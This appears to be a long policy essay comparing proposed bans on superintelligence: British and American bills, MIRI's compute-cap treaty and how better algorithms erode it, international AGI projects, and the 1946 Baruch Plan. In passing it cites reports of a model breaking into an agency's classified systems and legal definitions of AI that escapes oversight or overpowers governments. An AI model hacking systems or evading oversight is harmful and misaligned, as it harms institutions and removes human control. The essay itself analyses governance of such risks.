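The British one came first. ControlAI drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to the House of Commons on 8 September. The House of Lords had already debated an international moratorium in January. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the debate and thanked ControlAI for its support.

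Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote the American bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He announced the plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as AGI, and he and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September.

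The table compares the two. The British penalties and precursors come from the draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or overpower the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
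| Earlier steps it restricts | Computing power, four dangerous skills and automated AI research | Any of six "precursor" traits, and for now any system trained with 10^25 FLOP or more |
| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | The "corporate death penalty" |
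| International clause | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban | US policy would be to seek agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls |
| Status | Introduced without government support | Introduced, with little prospect of passing |

Under the British draft, a company with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of £1 billion, and about £1.4 million more for every day it continued. The court would also have to order the destruction of its models, apart from anything needed as evidence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, compares the American prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

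The American pause would begin at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the British draft has no end date either, so both go further than the FLI statement, although a later legislature could repeal them.

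Neither bill can stop a project in another country. The British draft applies if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work happens in the United Kingdom, so it could affect Google DeepMind's researchers in London even if their computers were abroad. It exempts work done entirely overseas. For other governments, the draft is mainly evidence of British intentions. It binds the Crown, so ministries as well as companies would have to obey it, which matters to a rival worried about a secret state project.

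The draft also puts unusual pressure on ministers to negotiate. They would have to host or co-host at least two ministerial meetings a year on superintelligence and report annually to Parliament on their progress towards a treaty. They would also have to plan for a possible superintelligence project abroad, including how to coordinate the armed forces and intelligence services, though the draft doesn't specify what those forces would do.

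The British ban would take effect whether or not other countries adopted one, and the American sponsors' summary includes no such condition. This is risky in the kind of race described earlier, because a state that holds back alone does worst. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI will require cooperation with China, and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent. A domestic ban might make such talks easier by showing that the United States was serious, but it would also give up something American negotiators could have traded for Chinese restraint.

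Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that Parliament very rarely passes private members' bills, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government is considering narrower measures instead. The American bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

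### Can a law ban something that nobody has built?

A criminal law must define what it prohibits, and legislators have found this difficult with superintelligence, even when the same people did the drafting. Before his bill, Sobel proposed an amendment to another law, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition: AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's website defines superintelligence more simply as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. A 2025 American bill would create a programme to test for systems that match human thinking in most areas and work alone for long periods. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that these systems might also modify themselves to escape control.

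Some of these definitions are based on ability and others on power, so a system may meet one kind but not the other. The American bill could cover an AI system that outperforms people at most office work but cannot threaten a government, while the British bill might not. A system that was useless for everything except hacking could meet the British definition if it could disable the police or the intelligence services. Miotti's essay quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If a model could do the same to British systems, a prosecutor could argue that it already met the legal definition of superintelligence.

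The American wording also changed within weeks. The sponsors' summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The bill itself, as Stan describes it, covers only AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The summary's definition would cover AGI and perhaps some systems already in use. The bill's later definition is narrower, but it still includes AI much less capable than what most researchers mean by superintelligence.

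Supporters reply that a law can ban the steps that lead to superintelligence, which are easier to recognise. The British draft takes this approach, requiring ministers to monitor the supply of AI computing power and to restrict four AI skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A developer would commit an offence by deliberately trying to make a system materially better at any of these. A developer who improved one of these skills by accident could also be convicted. The court would presume that the work had created a substantial risk of superintelligence, but the prosecution would have to show that the developer ignored that risk or took it when a reasonable expert would not have.

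The draft sets the same maximum penalty for automated AI research as for building superintelligence. It defines automated AI research as research that AI systems carry out to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy", meaning that they help set its aims or methods without a person approving these before each important stage. This definition is more precise than most proposed red lines, and it might well cover the work that Anthropic's models were completing in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. But it shares a loophole with red lines drawn at full autonomy, since a company could comply by having someone approve each stage without really understanding it.

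The American bill is blunter. It would ban any system with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first trait it lists is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate such research and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. It would apply to anyone who developed, possessed, funded or deployed one, and both deliberate and reckless violations could be crimes.

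The bill does reach as far as Reason says, but this doesn't show that a ban is impossible to define. Sanders and Casar also want to pause advanced AI, so they may not see the breadth as a mistake. The breadth is a bigger problem for the coalition behind the FLI statement, whose members say people can have AI that helps cure diseases without building superintelligence. The abilities on these lists are useful for ordinary work. A model that finds security flaws, for example, can help defenders fix them. Banning the precursors makes the law easier to apply but gives up some of the benefits the campaign promised to protect.

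Banning precursors doesn't remove the vagueness either. A judge would still have to decide what "could lead to" superintelligence or what counts as a "material improvement". Under the British draft, the standard is whether an expert in testing AI would see a meaningful increase in the skill. Ministers could set test scores as evidence and would have to review their reasoning at least every six months. Hendrycks and Khoja defended vague red lines by observing that laws often use vague words, but the comparison suits a domestic ban better than deterrence. A court can hear evidence before it punishes anyone, and under the British draft a minister could suspend a suspicious project for a fixed period. A court's decision or a suspension is much easier to reverse than the sabotage of a data centre.

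Both bills also treat automated AI research as a main warning sign, much as Hendrycks and Khoja do. If the threshold is too vague for a law, that objection applies at least as strongly to a threat of attack. But a treaty needs a definition that all its members share, which these bills don't provide. The British definition depends on danger to the United Kingdom, and the summary of the American bill refers to undermining the US government. A Chinese law on the same pattern would protect Chinese institutions, and each government could then decide that its own system was legal because it threatened only foreigners.

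## A treaty that caps computing power

A limit on computing power would avoid many disputes over definitions, because a threshold such as 10^24 operations means the same thing to China and the United States. The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from MIRI, the employer of David Abecassis, who criticized MAIM's red lines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles under which the United States and China would stop the growth of general AI capabilities at home and then bring other countries in.

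The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The exact wording would matter little, because the treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded its limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. A government could not defend a huge training run by arguing that the resulting AI fell outside the definition because it would threaten only foreigners.

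### The terms of the MIRI draft

The main limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the size of the run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
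- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training developers give a model after its initial training. This limit is mainly for models that existed before the treaty.

These numbers are low compared with existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by then 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 had passed 10^25, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but settled for limiting computation because abilities are hard to predict. They chose a low cap because one set too high could be disastrous, and because they wanted some margin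 for better algorithms.

The second set of rules covers hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but many companies and some universities. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it to a declared site. Owners could keep their chips, use them remotely and continue running existing models. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy new chips, which would give them a reason to join.

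An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. The head of the technical body could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues value this arrangement because neither power could weaken the treaty alone. But either could also block a tighter cap, which the treaty might need often. Taiwan, home to TSMC, would need a separate arrangement like the one under which it already accepts international nuclear inspections.

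### Other versions of a cap

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, published a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty has the same limits on training and chips but shares power much more widely. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. It would decide most questions by majority vote, so the United States and China could be outvoted on the cap even if they agreed with each other. Smaller countries might find this fairer, but it is hard to imagine either great power accepting it.

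The two texts also differ on medium-sized training runs. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a developer could go ahead if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. Under the MIRI version, the developer could not go ahead without explicit approval.

Miotti had proposed a global compute cap in 2023, in a draft treaty written with Akash Wasil. It would have banned training above an agreed threshold and started negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which anyone could run an AI system to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. This would restrict the reasoning a system does after training, which a training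 cap doesn't cover.

### How far 16 chips could get

The 16-chip rule limits how much computation a developer could run without inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their rated speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Those times depend on how precisely the chips calculate. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, which is its speed with 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, 16 chips perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need 14.6 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The shorter times assume 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but about twice as fast to process. Since the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, the shorter times apply to a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers.

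Few developers would wait two years for one model, but the same run would take one year with 32 chips and 100 days with about 117. At 2025 prices, 117 chips would cost about $3.7 million, which many companies could afford. The rule therefore works only if governments can find fairly small clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect this to become difficult below about 100 chips.

The post-training limit of 10^23 operations is easier to break. Developers have published many of the larger models for anyone to download, and a group with sixteen legal, unmonitored chips, worth $500,000, could train one of these models past the limit in just over 73 days. Scher and colleagues think a treaty could prevent large modifications of published models, but their assumptions about speed make this hard to believe.

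### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap also grows weaker over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, so the same 10^24 FLOP buys a more capable model each year. If the operations needed for some ability fall by a factor of g every year, an ability that takes C operations today will fit under a limit of L operations after

t = log(C / L) / log(g) years.

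Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, is about 3. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the treaty's limit, would take 10^22 after about 4.2 years, and a developer could then reach it without telling anyone. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that the factor is about 6, which would reduce the time to about 2.6 years.

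The draft has already lost some of its margin in this way. At a threefold rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would have needed only 10^24 FLOP by August 2026, nine months after MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues had warned that models at the cap might be much more capable by the time a treaty took effect.

The 16-chip rule would weaken at the same rate. To hold unmonitored developers to the same level of ability, the technical body would have to cut the allowance by two-thirds every year. The allowance would fall below one H100 after about two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers within another year or two. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

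The true rate at these scales is uncertain and may be lower. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In an invented example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many real improvements follow this pattern, rates measured at the frontier overstate how fast a low cap erodes.

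*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slower progress in small training runs. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take more than seven years. But 10^19 FLOP is a thousandth of the MIRI draft's lower threshold. The tests were also fairly easy, and companies may know methods they haven't published.

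Progress can also be faster than the average rate. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7, according to the 2024 estimate. Another jump of that size could use up two years of a cap's margin before anyone could lower the cap.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for different caps

Kaplan disclosed that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that most proposed caps are higher than they look. That total includes post-training, backslashN notes, and many of the models took considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms.

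The table applies the formula above to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. It gives the number of years before a developer could build an equally capable model within each limit if research continued at the same rate.

| Limit on training | Where it comes from | Years at threefold progress | Years at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's cap | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | The American bill's temporary pause | 2.1 | 1.3 |
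| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's cap | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's threshold for monitoring | 8.4 | 5.1 |

Aguirre's training cap would not have stopped most of Anthropic's 2026 models and would allow runs ten times as large. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would stop a run of 10^26 but might delay an equally capable model by only a year or two. MIRI's cap would stay effective for longer but restrict AI development much more at first, since it allows less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Governments would have to choose between a cap that industry could tolerate and one that would still be effective in three years.

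Vladimir Nesov drew a less gloomy conclusion in a reply to backslashN. He pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that its strongest ones, sold as Mythos and Fable, may have taken more computation. He guesses that the first Fable 5 model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. That would occupy about 23,000 H100s for 100 days, running at half their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000. If Nesov is right, a country could not yet easily hide a project at the 2026 frontier, but one year of sixfold progress would reduce the requirement to about 3,900 chips.

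Post-training further weakens any rule that counts only the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after that first stage. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. The MIRI draft avoids the simplest form of this loophole by counting reinforcement learning as training, but people could still improve an old model on a few unmonitored chips.

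In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies limit loss instead of computation. Each would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. This has an advantage over a compute cap, under which a better pretraining algorithm would give a company a more capable model for the same number of operations. With a limit on loss, the company would have to stop sooner, because the better algorithm lowers the loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He warned that limiting only pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Companies also measure loss on different data, so two governments would first have to agree on a common test.

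Anthropic would rather combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they perform. Independent evaluators would have access to each company's internal work. These measures are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is. But a finished model can be tested only after training, when a government that wanted to cheat would already have it. An inspector can apply a compute cap before the training run starts, although compute is a poor measure of danger.

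### Why the draft also bans research

A treaty could keep lowering the cap to offset erosion. Scher and colleagues would try to stop the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Their treaty covers work that would greatly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computation they need, methods for training a model across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would permit some of this research under supervision and ban the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

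Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend the ban by pointing to the steady threefold improvement and the risk of sudden jumps like the transformer. They also worry that someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less computation than current methods, and counting chips would then achieve little.

Another proposal, called Plan A, takes almost the opposite approach. As backslashN describes it, the plan would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. No state would then need to fear that a rival had a secret method. But Anthropic's figures count against the plan, because if small clusters can train strong models, publishing the methods helps anyone with an unmonitored cluster.

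The research ban lacks much of the precision that makes a compute cap attractive. An inspector can check whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but somebody has to judge whether an idea would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares's simpler, harsher version restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research on forms of AI beyond machine learning. That leaves less room for argument but would also restrict a lot of harmless work. The list of approved techniques solves the problem for monitored runs, because any new technique is illegal until the technical body approves it, but it wouldn't help with a mathematician working in a notebook or a student with a few chips.

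If most of the progress comes from data, as Patel and Han's results suggest, a ban on new algorithms alone would leave the larger source of improvement unrestricted. The MIRI draft includes the selection and generation of data among the methods used to create frontier models. But companies collect, clean and buy text for many purposes, so building a better dataset may look like ordinary business until someone trains a model on it.

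American law could also be an obstacle. The draft's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this doctrine violated free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for a much larger and less secretive field.

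The draft is also becoming outdated. It lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would need to control their use as well as their training, with more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic's figure of 26% of its research in August 2026 suggests that this point is close. A treaty that froze training in December 2026 would leave those models running. To check that nobody was using them for banned research, inspectors would have to read what people ask their AI systems to do, which is much more invasive than counting chips.

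### Adoption in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a sequence of six stages, which they present as one possible path and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, tell each other about their most important AI systems every year, and give notice of large training runs.
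3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Members work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

The early stages require little of a government, and since MAIM calls for similar exchanges, it could take some of them while still believing in deterrence. But a slow start would weaken a fixed cap, because improving algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If the first three stages took three years, an ability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the beginning would fit under a cap of 10^24 by the end, even at the threefold rate. At the sixfold rate, the starting figure would be about 2 × 10^26, which is more than most 2026 Claude models took. Negotiators would need to set the cap last, or agree at the outset that it would fall every year.

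The treaty has no end date, and the halt could last for decades. It might be lifted once researchers had been solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) for several years and experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to do the work. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

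The treaty fills some of the gaps in the FLI statement. The United States and China would decide whether the conditions had been met, and both would have to agree. The public would get no direct say, and other countries could only send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the treaty would let the remaining members respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

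### The costs

Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge that their treaty would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, give governments intrusive new powers, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They generally reply that racing to superintelligence is worse, and argue that no other industry would accept even a 10% risk of human extinction.

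On lost benefits, they point out that people could keep using today's models and developers could keep building specialised ones. This argument is stronger now than when they wrote, because the models a treaty would preserve are much better. But the same progress means a halt would forgo more, since current systems are making discoveries in mathematics and their successors would presumably make others.

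Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would destroy existing AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Under the actual draft, a country that seized its own monitored data centres could start training at once. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they want people to keep the benefits of AI chips and are optimistic about monitoring.

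The objection to the treaty's intrusive powers is harder to dismiss. Governments would track computer equipment, inspect private training runs and question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power, and that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Comparing the treaty's powers with that concentration of power is fair if the alternative is a superintelligence that obeys a few people. But if superintelligence turned out to be decades away, the world would have accepted the surveillance without avoiding any harm.

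Scher and colleagues argue that the American lead is worth little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so China has to be part of any deal. That explains why the United States should want a treaty instead of a unilateral pause, but it doesn't explain why a president who thought six months was enough to win would sign one. The government in Katzke and Futerman's example wouldn't hold back either. They accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they expect political will to appear only when leaders understand the danger.

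## A single international body that alone may build advanced AI

A cap on computing power does not settle who may build more advanced AI if governments ever lift it. MIRI proposes a long halt followed by a single project under international monitoring. Other proposals would create such a project at the outset and ban all competitors. Their supporters expect governments to give up their own projects more willingly if they receive a share in the only legal one.

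### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They argue that auditing a finished model comes too late, since the model may acquire dangerous abilities during training. They think someone must watch the training and be able to stop it, and that this requires putting all such work in one place.

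Outside the consortium, training above a set amount of computation would be illegal. The suggested limit, 10^24 FLOP, is the one MIRI chose two years later. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs, and would check that other members were doing the same. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. That is optimistic, since companies such as Google and Meta train in their own data centres and would be reporting on themselves. In the longer run, members would also keep a register of AI chips and deny chips, designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would stay legal.

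The consortium's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific results in narrow fields, such as new medicines, which are easy to share with every member. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would share the profits. GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, so a consortium founded in December 2026 would have to either start with much more dangerous models or work on ones weaker than its members already use.

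The site, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be among the most secure on Earth and have no internet connection. Staff would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The project is a poor example because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the atomic bomb's design to Moscow.

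Any country could join, but open membership conflicts with tight security. Under the proposed solution, all members would take part in the moratorium, while a small, carefully chosen group of experts would do the most advanced research. Most members would then give up their own projects in return for promised benefits from a laboratory they couldn't see into.

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing moratoria at home, which could later grow into a treaty. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the consortium with a global compute cap, which the consortium could exceed once world leaders and AI experts had decided it was safe.

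### A longer ban in "A Narrow Path"

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and create regulators to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second would add international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would concentrate on building transformative AI that people could control.

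The plan keeps a joint laboratory, called GUARD, and a ban on its competitors. MAGIC could have moved on to powerful general-purpose AI as soon as it judged its methods safe, but the 20-year goal applies to everyone, including GUARD. A reader on the forum LessWrong suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions. That might win over the industry, but it would also give the laboratory a commercial reason to hurry.

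Besides limiting computing power, *A Narrow Path* forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. To spare ordinary software, ControlAI limited this rule to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Another reader pointed out that this definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The rule addresses the intelligence recursion directly, but after 2026, when AI is already doing much of the work at AI companies, it would disrupt far more research than it would have in 2024.

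### Joint projects that tolerate rivals

Many proposals for joint development do not include a ban. People often call them a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and run together. A comment on *A CERN for AI is a distraction. Push for an IAEA instead* reports that the Simon Institute, a think tank, found the name applied to 14 proposals and three existing projects, with aims ranging from testing models to building them.

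Some of these plans would add a competitor to the race. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* calls for Europe to build its own frontier models and catch up with the United States and China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends a partnership of middle powers, which could specialise in reliable AI and gain more influence over global rules. Either project might benefit its members, but neither gives the United States or China a reason to restrain its own AI development.

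In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a project that would start small and eventually overtake its rivals. Companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres, because thieves could otherwise take whatever the project built. They would then work on safety together and agree on a plan for going further before pooling their resources to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would share it with the world. Countries outside the project would face no legal ban at first, and members would watch them through ordinary espionage.

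He would also let members commit gradually, so that nobody would have to take a large risk at any one time. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign pledges that took effect only once enough others had signed.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, bases its model on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so these decisions also needed the agreement of some European countries. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. Four years later, a new agreement capped the American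 vote at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement and adds a ban. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could train models using more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project only with its approval, and would have to show that those models could do little to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, using training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

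The proposals differ most in how they distribute control. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Brundage | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build | The consortium alone, above 10^24 FLOP | Anyone at first, though the project aims to get far ahead | The project's contractors, and others above 10^27 FLOP only with its approval |
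| Who votes | Not specified | Governments and the public, with wider approval for bigger decisions and some decisions by randomly chosen people | Governments, in proportion to their shares, with 52% for the United States |
| Who holds the weights | The consortium, at an isolated site | The project, in highly secure data centres | The founding members, each with an encrypted part |
| Who benefits | All member states | Everyone, through remote access, weaker models and scientific results | Investors and members, with a smaller share for other countries that obey the limits |

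Under Forethought's proposal, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out the second condition. Companies may buy up to 23% of the shares, and their shares carry no votes. If they bought the full amount and all other shareholders voted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to take major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

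### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed one for nuclear energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a country that legally ran its own uranium plants could secretly divert material to bombs. If an international authority ran every dangerous plant, inspectors could treat any such plant run by a country as a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

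The same reasoning applies to AI. An inspector who finds a very large training run outside the only legal site can identify it as a violation without knowing what the developer intends. A compute cap with no exceptions gives inspectors the same advantage, so this is a reason to prefer a monopoly to licensed national projects, but not a reason to prefer a monopoly to a cap.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The authority would own or control the world's dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than any violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose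 of its stock only after the control system was working, and Baruch gave no date for this.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with a treaty to ban atomic weapons. Countries that had them would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Countries would work out controls separately and punish violators under their own laws. The Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council.

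Each side wanted the other to make its hardest concession first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened a closed country to inspectors and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviet Union also expected countries friendly to the United States to dominate the authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations.

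The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign that takes the plan as its model, says the plan nearly achieved its goals. It was further from success than the vote suggests, because an international monopoly on nuclear technology would have been worthless without the consent of the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

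The order of steps caused the deadlock, but a different order might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had set up a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to stop it on any terms. The episode does show that a state that is behind will see "controls first" as a way of keeping it behind.

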